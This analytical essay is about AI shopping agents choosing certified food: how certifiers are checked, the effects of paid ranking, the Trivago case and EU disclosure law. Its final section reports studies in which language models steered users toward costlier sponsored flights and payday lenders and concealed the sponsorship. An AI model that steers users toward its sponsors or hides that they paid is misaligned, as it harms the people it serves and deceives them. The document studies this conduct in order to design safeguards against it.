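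The Commission also proposed a Green Claims Directive in March 2023, which would have gone further. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, companies would have needed scientific evidence for environmental claims, and an accredited body would have checked claims and labelling schemes in advance. National authorities would also have vetted new private schemes. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiators cancelled their final meeting. The Commission later said it would withdraw the proposal only if governments insisted on covering 30 million very small businesses, according to Euronews (2025).

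The proposal then remained unresolved for more than a year. On 4 November 2026, the *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed dropping laws that had failed to win enough support. The same day, Austria's economic chamber, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the definitive withdrawal of the Green Claims proposal, which it considered too bureaucratic. Companies in the EU therefore can't make vague environmental claims but have no clear way to prove precise ones. Gros (2026) had pointed out this gap in August in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*. An agent's operator can't assume that a public authority has checked the standard behind a green label, so it will have to read the standard itself.

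### Who should set the list

An operator can let users choose the labels, follow a community's own authorities, or set a default for everyone. All three have problems, but a wrong default does the most damage because most people never change it.

If 30% of halal households reject stunned meat, a default that accepts both certifiers A and B gives those households a stunned bird 60% of the time, so 18% of all halal chicken orders break the user's rule. A default that accepts only B prevents these breaches, but the other 70% of households lose six of their ten options. If that costs them an extra dollar a bird, 100,000 halal households would together pay $3.6 million more a year to prevent about 936,000 breaches, or just under $4 per breach.

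The agent can avoid most of this trade-off by asking users. It should ask about practices rather than organisations, because many people know whether they eat stunned meat but have never heard of the certifier. If 80% of households of each kind answer, the loose default breaks the rule in 3.6% of orders instead of 18%. The agent then matches the answer to certifiers, so a new certifier with the right rules can qualify without anyone changing their settings. Users shouldn't have to answer ten questions before their first order. The agent can ask about stunning when they first order meat, and about vanilla when they first order ice cream.

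Some users don't know which labels satisfy their values, or think that the decision isn't theirs to make. They may want to follow their mosque, a council of scholars or, for vegans, a national society. These bodies have a better claim than a technology company to say what a commitment requires, and they often hear about problems at a slaughterhouse first. But a council may run its own certifier and collect fees from the producers it approves, which gives it a reason to leave rival certifiers off its list. Some members of a community also disagree with its leaders. The agent should therefore follow an authority only if the user names it, and never infer one from a surname or a postcode.

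The agent still needs a default for people who give no answer. For a strict value, it makes sense to start with the narrow list, tell the user so at the first order, and offer the wider one. A household that accepts stunned meat can switch to the wider list with one tap, but a household that rejects stunned meat may never discover that a default was too loose. A permanent narrow default would shield B's producers from competition, so the agent should keep asking until it gets an answer.

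For deforestation and other matters of degree, a label should add to a product's score according to what its standard requires, and an unlabelled product with good evidence should be able to score higher than a labelled one.

Whichever method it uses, the operator should publish the list, each certifier's rule and the reason for each exclusion. It should take no money from certifiers, and the people who maintain the list should not report to anyone who sells to producers. Excluded certifiers need a way to appeal, or the list will gradually come to protect the certifiers already on it. The operator should also tell households when a change to the list affects them, because otherwise they could end up buying food that meets a different standard from the one they chose.

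## Checking certificates that sellers pay for

A certifier with strict written rules may still enforce them leniently, because the businesses it inspects pay its fees and can take them elsewhere.

Suppose a certifier has 100 clients that each pay $5,000 a year, and honest inspections would fail ten of them. If those ten leave, the certifier loses $50,000 a year. But lenient inspections might lead to a scandal that drives away half its clients, who together pay $250,000 a year. With these invented figures, and counting only one year's fees, leniency is more profitable if the chance of a scandal is below 20% a year. The real chance may be much lower when customers can't check the product themselves.

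Lytton (2014) reports in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. US federal inspectors then found dead rodents, stagnant water and holes in the roof at two of its plants.

### What a certifier gains by revealing little

A certifier can serve buyers badly without lying to them. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a certifier that learns a product's quality and decides how much to reveal. If it has no competitors, its most profitable policy in a class of markets is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

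In an extreme example adapted from *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026), chickens vary in their value to buyers from $0 to $10, all values are equally likely, and only the producers know which chickens are worth more. Without labels, buyers pay the average, $5. A certifier then offers a label to any producer who pays just under $5. If buyers assume that an unlabelled chicken is worthless, every producer has to buy the label to sell anything. Buyers then learn nothing from the label and still pay $5, nearly all of which goes to the certifier.

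This result depends on the strong assumptions that there is one certifier, that producers know exactly how good their products are, and that buyers assume the worst about anything without a label. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The certifier is also more useful if producers can choose how good to make their products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows that its presence then raises quality, though to a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

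Celik and Strausz instead assumed that producers know only some of the facts about their products. A chicken producer, for example, knows how it slaughters its birds but may not know whether a supplier's gelatin contains pork. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything that sellers already know but does less new testing than it could, even when tests cost it nothing. An operator should therefore ask certifiers which tests they ran and what they found. It may have to insist, because certifiers that give only a pass or a fail typically keep the exact results confidential, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades*.

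A simple pass mark is not evidence of capture. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) show in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a certifier may charge so much for a very precise certificate that only some sellers buy it, so a cruder label can leave the market better informed. They point out that only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, which uses about twenty grades, while the much cruder Energy Star label has reached 96% of the American dishwasher market.

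Making buyers pay for certificates instead would not necessarily help. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification can be more informative when sellers pay, because buyers can then draw conclusions about a seller who has no certificate. If buyers pay, a missing certificate may only mean that nobody ordered one.

In all these models, the certifier can withhold information but cannot lie. The best evidence on what happens when certifiers can lie comes from pollution inspections in India.

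### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. No auditor could inspect a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about $480 on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

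Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
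3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spot, typically about ten days later. These visits, called back-checks, were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

To measure false reporting under the old arrangement, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the other plants. Auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

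At plants in the new scheme, that figure was about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants in the scheme, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the scheme still reported too many plants as just under the particle limit.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the scheme, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the strongest reason to, since the regulator rarely ordered closures or cut off utilities for small violations but often did so when pollution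 was more than ten times the limit.

### Which parts of the scheme worked

Every plant in the scheme got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Other patterns in the data give some clues.

| Part of the scheme | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | None, though extra income alone does not explain the change |
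| Back-checks | Tentative: auditors whose clients had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants outside the scheme |
| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began |

The evidence on bonuses relies on the assumption that nothing else changed for these plants at the start of the second year. Duflo and her co-authors also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable despite the back-checks. An auditor that receives a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the money.

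The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the estimate depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution.

Halal slaughter is harder to recheck than pollution, because tests on the meat can't show whether the slaughter followed the rules. A back-check would have to be an unannounced visit to the slaughterhouse, or a review of video from days the producer didn't choose.

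A shopping agent's operator can't assign certifiers to slaughterhouses. A regulator could, or an association of certifiers if its members agreed. But the operator can pay for back-checks and stop accepting certifiers that do badly. The Gujarat results suggest that it needs to do both, because plants cleaned up only where bad readings were likely to have serious consequences.

### A privacy seal that more often marked bad sites

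In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a unique email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware.

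SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 popular sites with the seal untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 popular sites without it. An agent that chose only sites with the seal would have sent its user to untrustworthy sites more than twice as often as one that chose only sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

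Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so if a seal is easy to get, they are more likely to apply. His historical data fit this account. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with it in January 2006.

SiteAdvisor did not test sites against TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those figures do not contradict Edelman's, since a certifier can reject some applicants and still attract an unusually bad group.

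A rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, did better. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and only three of the 287 popular sites with its seal were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to be confident that sites with the seal were safer than average. The programme later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

In November 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify its clients every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, required it to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each alleged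 missed check. According to Edelman, the seal could cost a client up to $7,999 a year.

After the settlement, New York's attorney general alleged in April 2017 that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for tracking software, according to the law firm Hunton. The privacy association IAPP reported that TRUSTe agreed to pay $100,000. The FTC had approved the children's privacy programme under which TRUSTe certified those sites, so an operator can't assume that an officially approved certifier does its checks.

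### Why kosher supervision became reliable

Seller-paid certification can work well, and Lytton's best example is kosher food in the United States, although it started badly. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. By the late 1930s the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

Private kosher agencies gradually replaced individual rabbis, whom producers had often paid directly. At the largest agency, the Orthodox Union, companies pay the central office, and inspectors receive a fixed salary whether or not a product passes. However, the agency itself still needs clients.

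In an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, Lytton explains why the agencies stay strict. Manufacturers want certification because it increases sales, and the agencies compete on their reputation for reliability. They also rely on one another's certifications. If one agency certifies vanilla extract and another certifies ice cream made with it, a mistake about the vanilla makes the ice cream non-kosher too, so the second agency has a strong reason to monitor the first. Five agencies control more than 80% of the market, which makes it easier for them to agree on standards and share warnings.

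The agencies also have demanding customers. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and 8% of them, or nearly a million people, are religious Jews. Many of them study labels, report suspicious products and pass on warnings. For example, someone might notice that a product labeled dairy-free lists milk powder as an ingredient.

According to Orthodox Union figures cited by Lytton, the agency certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol, and acts on about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. This ratio is not an error rate, because the agency can count only the problems it learns about. Lytton accepts that there is no objective measure of kosher standards, since rabbis interpret the law differently. He regards the agencies' frequent public alerts as evidence that they don't hide their mistakes.

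Kosher certification may also have become more reliable because the food being certified shifted from butchers' meat towards factory products. A factory can spread the cost of an inspection over hundreds of thousands of packets of biscuits, so it saves little by cheating. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision until it is sold, so a butcher who substituted ordinary meat saved much more on each sale. The halal household's chicken is closer to kosher meat than to biscuits in how much a seller could save by cheating.

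### When an agent reads the label

Some of these conditions still hold when an agent does the shopping. Manufacturers will still want certificates if agents filter by them. The ice cream certifier will still monitor the vanilla certifier, because that monitoring doesn't depend on anyone reading a label in a shop. It helps more with processed food than with a whole chicken, which has few ingredients for other agencies to certify.

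Reputation will matter only if agents distinguish between certifiers. An agent that tracks each certifier's record could even make reputation matter more, because a certifier dropped from a popular agent's list might lose thousands of households at once. The agent's operator would then have a great deal of power over certifiers, and its mistakes would do more damage.

People who let an agent choose their groceries have less reason to study packages or follow warnings. If the most observant families delegate their shopping, certifiers lose the scrutiny of the shoppers who are most likely to notice a bad certificate and hardest to replace. That also leaves families who still shop in person with less protection.

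Agents can do part of this work more thoroughly than most people. An agent could compare every ingredient list with the certifier's rules and read every alert before each order. It could also ask the household to photograph a few labels when the food arrives, to check that the certifier's mark is on the package. It would not hear a rumour at the mosque that a slaughterhouse had a new owner, so the operator should give users an easy way to report such rumours and have a person investigate them.

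### A procedure for checking certificates

The agent can do the first three of these steps before each order. The operator has to do the rest.

1. **Confirm the certificate with the certifier.** The agent looks up the certificate number in the certifier's own register, since a seller can forge or reuse an image of a certificate. If the certifier has no register, the operator asks it directly and records the reply.
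2. **Check what the certificate covers.** It should name the producer, the plant, the product and the standard. A certificate for whole chickens from one plant doesn't cover sausages from another, and one that permits stunning doesn't satisfy a household that rejects it.
3. **Check the dates.** The agent needs both the expiry date and the date of the last inspection. TRUSTe's missed checks show why an unexpired certificate isn't enough. The agent also looks for alerts and withdrawals.
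4. **Record who paid.** The operator notes who chose the certifier, who paid it, and whether the fee depended on the result. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, charged the same testing fee for products that failed as for those that passed, according to Lytton. A producer that changed certifiers soon after failing an inspection deserves extra attention.
5. **Retest a random sample.** The operator buys products anonymously from ordinary shops and sends them to a laboratory that neither the seller nor the certifier chose. For slaughter, it pays for unannounced visits.
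6. **Remove certifiers that fail too often.** The operator publishes the limit and the number of tests in advance, so that it can't adjust them to protect a profitable certifier.

If a certificate fails any of the first three steps and the value is a strict rule, the agent should leave the product out. If the certifier's register is merely unavailable, the agent can ask the household whether to wait or choose something else. If the value is a matter of degree, the agent can ignore the label.

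The operator should not reject a certificate just because the seller paid for it, since that would leave almost nothing on the list. Seller payment is more useful for deciding which certificates to check more closely. The operator should keep the results of any extra tests on suspicious producers separate from the random sample, because combining them would make the certifier look worse than it is.

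A failed retest also needs an explanation before it counts against the certifier. It should count if the certifier broke its own standard by approving the chicken, but if a shop put a forged mark on uncertified chicken, the shop is to blame.

### Three failures in 60 retests

If an operator retests 60 randomly chosen products from one certifier and three fail, the estimated failure rate is 5%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. A household that buys one certified chicken a week could be getting one that would fail the retest anywhere from about once every two years to seven times a year.

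Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If all 60 products passed, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%.

An operator might remove any certifier that fails three or more of 60 tests. The table shows how often this rule would remove certifiers with different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 95% |

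Removing certifiers after three failures in 60 tests would catch very bad ones, but it would also remove about one in eight of those with a true failure rate of 2%. Such a certifier could lose most of its business, so the operator should test further before deciding. It could treat three failures as a warning and then test 300 new products. If 15 of these fail, the estimated failure rate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. An operator that had promised to remove certifiers once the whole interval was above 2% would then have to remove this one. It should leave the first 60 tests out of the total. It ordered the follow-up only because they went badly, so including them would bias the result against the certifier.

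While these tests continue, the agent should share the first round's results with households that rely on the certifier and offer them an alternative. Some families will not accept even a 1% chance of forbidden meat, and others would rather wait than lose their usual brand.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Sixty chickens from one plant on one day could all fail for the same reason, so testing them would provide little evidence about the certifier's other plants. The operator should spread its tests across plants and months.

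Retesting need not be expensive. Suppose the 100,000 halal households in the earlier example rely on two certifiers, and checking each certifier takes 60 visits a year at $1,000 per visit. The total is $120,000 a year, or about 2.3 cents for each of the 5.2 million chickens the households buy.

Deciding who should run the tests is harder. An operator that earns commissions has its own reason to find few failures, so an outside body should choose the samples and publish every result. Each operator could pay that body a fixed contribution, as the central fund paid auditors in Gujarat, and have no say in which laboratory or inspector does the work.

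## Ranking products when sellers can pay

Once the agent has removed the chickens with bad certificates, it has to rank the rest. Sellers have paid search engines for better positions for more than twenty years, so there is good evidence on the effects of paid placement. Some of it favours the practice, mainly because ads help people find sellers that a search engine has overlooked.

### How a search-ad auction works

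A search engine typically runs an auction each time someone searches. Sellers bid for a click, and the search engine ranks their ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance that the user will click on that ad. Each seller then pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the seller below, which is usually less than it bid.

In this invented auction, three businesses want to reach someone who is searching for chicken.

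| Seller | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × click rate | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halal butcher | $0.60 | 10% | 6 cents | 1 | $0.40 |
| Poultry producer | $1.00 | 4% | 4 cents | 2 | $0.50 |
| Meal-kit company | $2.00 | 1% | 2 cents | 3 | The minimum |

The butcher wins with the lowest bid because people are most likely to click on its ad. With a 10% chance of a click, it needs to pay only $0.40 a click to match the producer's 4 cents. The meal-kit company bids the most but ranks last. It pays the search engine's minimum price because no advertiser ranks below it. OpenAI's help page gives no such formula for ChatGPT's ads.

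Predicted clicks are a poor guide to whether a product satisfies a user's rule. *Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (Athey and Ellison, 2011) points out that ranking by predicted clicks can reward misleading or overly broad ads, because a seller that attracts more clicks can keep its position while paying less per click. If the producer changes "halal, stunned before slaughter" to "halal-friendly" and its click rate doubles to 8%, its score rises to 8 cents and it overtakes the butcher without raising its bid. Charging per sale instead of per click doesn't remove the incentive to write such ads if the auction weights bids by predicted sales.

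The same analysis shows that an ad with broad appeal can displace one that serves a smaller group well, even when the displaced ad would do more good. This is a problem for shoppers who follow rules that only a minority shares.

### A score that mixes value and payment

An agent that recommends a single chicken has no separate row of ads to auction. If its operator wants payment to count, the simplest way is to add it to the score that ranks the products:

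*score = value to the user + weight × seller's payment*

The weight is how many dollars of value to the user the operator treats as equal to one dollar of payment. At a weight of 0, payment has no effect on the ranking, and at a weight of 1, a dollar paid to the operator counts as much as a dollar of value to the user.

In the next invented example, a product's value to the user is its worth to the household minus its price. Product C breaks the household's value rule, so it is worth nothing.

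| Product | Value to the user | Seller's payment | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | $0.20 | 8.00 | 8.20 | 8.60 |
| B | $7 | $1.50 | 7.00 | 8.50 | 11.50 |
| C | $0 | $4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |

B overtakes A once the weight passes about 0.77, and C wins once it passes 2.8. The operator could try to exclude C by giving forbidden products a value of −$100, but at a weight of 3, C's seller could still win by paying a little over $37. No seller would pay that much to sell a chicken, but a seller of furniture or holidays might. A strict rule should therefore be applied as a filter before scoring, so that C is excluded whatever its seller pays.

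B still ranks ahead of A after filtering. B is a permitted chicken, so the value-breach rate is zero and the household has no obvious reason to complain. But this is capture, because each order leaves the household $1 worse off and the operator $1.30 better off. Over the 5.2 million chickens that 100,000 households buy in a year, the households would lose $5.2 million and the operator would gain nearly $6.8 million.

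The seller's payment only moves money to the operator, and the seller will try to recover it through its prices, so B isn't the better choice overall just because the operator gains more than the household loses. The household also asked the agent to choose on its behalf, not to maximise everyone's combined gains.

Few operators would write this formula down. A ranking system that learns to maximise revenue can behave the same way without an explicit weight, so an auditor would have to infer the weight from the agent's choices. For example, if B overtakes A only when B's payment passes $1.20, an extra dollar of payment offsets a dollar of lost value, so the weight is 1.

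### What paid placement can tell a shopper

Sellers have information about their products that an agent lacks, and their bids can reveal some of it. In Athey and Ellison's model, each seller knows its own chance of meeting a shopper's need, and all sellers earn the same profit when they do. If that profit is $5 and three sellers have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, a click is worth $3 to the first, $1.50 to the second and $0.50 to the third. The most useful seller can afford to bid the most, so the auction lists the sellers in order of usefulness. A shopper who starts at the top and stops once satisfied clicks about 1.7 times on average, compared with 2.1 times if the order is random.

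Two of the model's assumptions fail for halal chicken. The first is that shoppers can tell whether a seller has met their need, so a seller that fails them earns nothing. A household can't tell whether its chicken was slaughtered properly, so a seller that breaks the rule still makes the sale. The second is that all sellers earn the same profit per sale. In the earlier example, the producer that skips proper slaughter and inspection earns $6 a sale, while its honest rival earns $5. If the dishonest producer persuades 55% of visitors to buy and the honest one persuades 60%, a click is worth $3.30 to the dishonest producer and $3 to the honest one, so the auction would rank the dishonest producer first.

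This kind of help is also less useful to agents than to people, because an agent can read a hundred listings in little time. Athey and Ellison believe their assumptions fit price-comparison sites less well than search engines, where people often mean different things by the same words. An agent that already has a household's rules, budget and usual brands is closer to a price-comparison site.

The field evidence is more encouraging. Sahni and Zhang (*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, 2020) analysed an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a widely used search engine. For two months, the search engine moved some ads from the centre of the results page to the side for a randomly chosen group. Everyone else saw the usual page, which had 20% more ads in the centre.

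People who saw more ads made 2.47% more searches, according to the October 2020 draft of the study. If ads were only a nuisance, these people should have used the search engine less. The increase was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine and could presumably have switched easily.

New websites benefited most from the extra ads. The newest tenth of sites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. The effect on searches was also stronger where the unpaid results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks, and in states where more local businesses had recently set up websites. Sahni and Zhang conclude that advertisers supplied relevant information that the search engine had missed. Search engines judge a site partly by how many other sites link to it, and a new site has few links. A new halal butcher with no reviews faces much the same problem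 with a shopping agent.

More searches don't prove that people bought better products, and certainly not that the products met a standard buyers couldn't check. The experiment also compared two levels of openly displayed advertising, so it provides little evidence about payments hidden inside an agent's score. If the problem is that the agent has no record of the butcher, the operator could let the butcher submit its products and certificate for free. The operator might need to charge a small fixed fee to deter thousands of junk submissions, but paying it wouldn't have to improve a seller's rank.

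### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago, a hotel price-comparison site, used a mixed score while telling Australian television viewers that they could easily use it to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer in large green type and three more in smaller type. Users had to click a button to see the rest. Booking sites bid for position by offering Trivago a fee for each click.

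Australia's consumer regulator took Trivago to court, and in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court examined how the company picked the top offer. Trivago's algorithm gave each offer a composite score based mainly on the room price and the fee per click, and displayed the offer with the highest score. Offers with a fee below a certain minimum didn't appear, however cheap the room was.

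In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest available. Most price differences were small, with the top offer within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. But when the top offer was not the cheapest, it came with a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

The two computer scientists who gave evidence disagreed about how much the fee mattered, and auditors of shopping agents could easily have the same dispute. The regulator's expert, Bajanov, trained a model to predict which offers had won, and in that model the fee had a relative importance of 53 to 59% and the room price about 1%. Trivago's expert, Parkes, instead varied the prices and fees and calculated how the winners would change. He put the importance of price at 46 to 60% and the fee at 34 to 45%.

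They were answering different questions. Parkes argued that offers with a chance of winning had similar prices, so price did little to explain which of them won, even though a much higher price would have ruled any of them out. He compared this to renting a flat in a neighbourhood where rents are about the same. Natural light seems to decide which flat people choose, but only because no landlord charges much more than the others. Payment sensitivity is closer to Parkes's measure, because it measures the effect of changing only the payment. The judge considered the fee a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures.

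Parkes also argued, much as Athey and Ellison did, that higher bids might signal better offers. In his samples, the top offer tended to have better extras, such as free cancellation or breakfast, than the cheapest one. The judge refused to infer that bids reflected quality, because neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids. Parkes also hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, so the court couldn't tell whether they justified the higher price.

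In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the same judge considered the harm. Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked on offers about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks were on the top offer. About 57 million clicks were on top offers that were not the cheapest. Allowing for cancellations, users paid about A$30 million more for their rooms than they would have for the cheapest offers. Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from these clicks than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers.

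The court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties and barred it for five years from presenting its top offers as the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive when they were not. Trivago had lost an appeal against the 2020 judgment, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

The penalty was smaller than the extra revenue, but Trivago kept little of its revenue as profit. From 2017 to 2019, it spent about three quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising.

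A shopping agent that used a similar score could do more damage. Trivago's users could open the full list and compare prices, although few did, but an agent that buys on its own may not show users a list at all.

### What the law requires of paid rankings

LendEDU, an American website that compared student loans and other financial products, promised impartiality more explicitly. In 2020 the FTC alleged that the site had described its rankings as objective and unaffected by advertisers' payments while selling them to the highest bidder. It also alleged that LendEDU's employees, or their relatives, friends and associates, had written or made up 90% of the 126 Trustpilot reviews of the site. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, and the FTC's final order prohibits it from misrepresenting how payment influences its content.

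The Australian court and the FTC both objected to misleading claims about payment, not to payment itself. An operator might therefore comply with both orders without changing its ranking, as long as it stopped presenting that ranking as impartial.

Since 28 May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. The ban applies even to a company that never claims to be impartial. As with the ban on unapproved green labels, an enforcement agency doesn't have to show that the results misled anyone.

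The payment can be indirect. Directive (EU) 2019/2161, which introduced the ban, gives the example of a higher commission per sale that leads to a higher rank. General charges such as listing fees don't count unless the company intends them to improve a product's rank. A flat 3% commission from every seller would therefore probably not need this disclosure, but commissions varying from 2% to 10% would if the agent used them in ranking.

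The same directive requires services that let people search for products from different sellers to explain the main factors behind their rankings and the relative importance of each. The explanation must be directly accessible from the results page. General search engines are exempt from these requirements. They had a similar duty under another EU regulation from 2019, which the European Commission proposed repealing in November 2025.

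It is less clear how these rules apply to agents. The legal definition of a ranking covers the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so a shortlist of three chickens in a chat probably counts. But an agent that restocks the kitchen under a standing instruction may buy the chicken without showing any results. In either case, the two rules require only disclosure, so an operator can still put B ahead of A if it tells the household that B's seller paid.

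### Language models that know who the sponsors are

Trivago's engineers chose how much the fee affected the ranking, but an operator that uses a language model can name the sponsors in the model's instructions and let the model determine how much sponsorship affects the ranking.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models. In the main experiment, each model acted as a travel-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. A user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one that cost about half as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

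Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The researchers also tested other situations, some with fewer models.

| Situation | Result |
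|---|---|
| The user asks to book a particular flight that has no sponsor | Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast always did, and GPT-5.1 did in 88% of trials |
| The model brings up the sponsored alternative | On average, models concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time |
| The user asks a maths question, and the sponsors sell study help | All the models tried to solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Opus also promoted a sponsor in 25% of answers, and GPT-5.1 never did |
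| The user is in financial trouble, and the sponsors are payday lenders | Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a lender at most 1% of the time, and every other model did so at least 60% of the time |

The 88% for GPT-5.1 is an average across all trial types. The paper's abstract gives 94%, which matches the model's rate when reasoning was on and users seemed poor.

None of these tests involved a religious or ethical commitment. The closest parallel is a version in which the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight. On average, the models still recommended the unaffordable flight 21% of the time. The highest rates came mostly from weaker models, such as Claude 3 Haiku at 82%. Ordinary software could have prevented these failures by removing unaffordable flights before the model saw them, and it could remove chicken that breaks a value rule in the same way.

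Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1% and 20% and estimated how much weight each model gave to the user's benefit and to the company's. Their formula was similar to the mixed score above, but added a term for the model's general readiness to recommend a sponsor. Most models responded to the user's finances, but less consistently to the commission. An operator might therefore get much of the steering it wants just by telling the model who the sponsors are. An auditor who only varied a sponsor's commission could miss this effect, and should also compare sponsored sellers with unsponsored ones.

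Telling a model to put the user first is not a reliable safeguard. When instructed to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but often still more than the instruction implied they should. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more in nearly every case, often over 90% of the time.

These results come from one task, in which price was the main difference between two flights. The researchers influenced the models only through instructions, not training.

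In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some of the ten were newer than any model in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. They mentioned payday lenders to users in financial trouble 96% of the time. That figure comes from a keyword search that also counted warnings against such loans, but a manual check suggested that such warnings were rare.

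GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials. Maier and colleagues estimate that the rate in the original study was roughly 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies. If so, an operator can't rely on an earlier test even when the model's name is the same. No one seems to have published the same tests on the leading companies' current models.

Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A household that has handed over its weekly shopping to an agent won't be there to ask, so the operator would have to make the table a fixed step in the agent's procedure. The table also has to include the better product. If an operator excludes sellers that pay too little, as Trivago did, a neutral table of the remaining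 products will still mislead users.

### Comparing the safeguards

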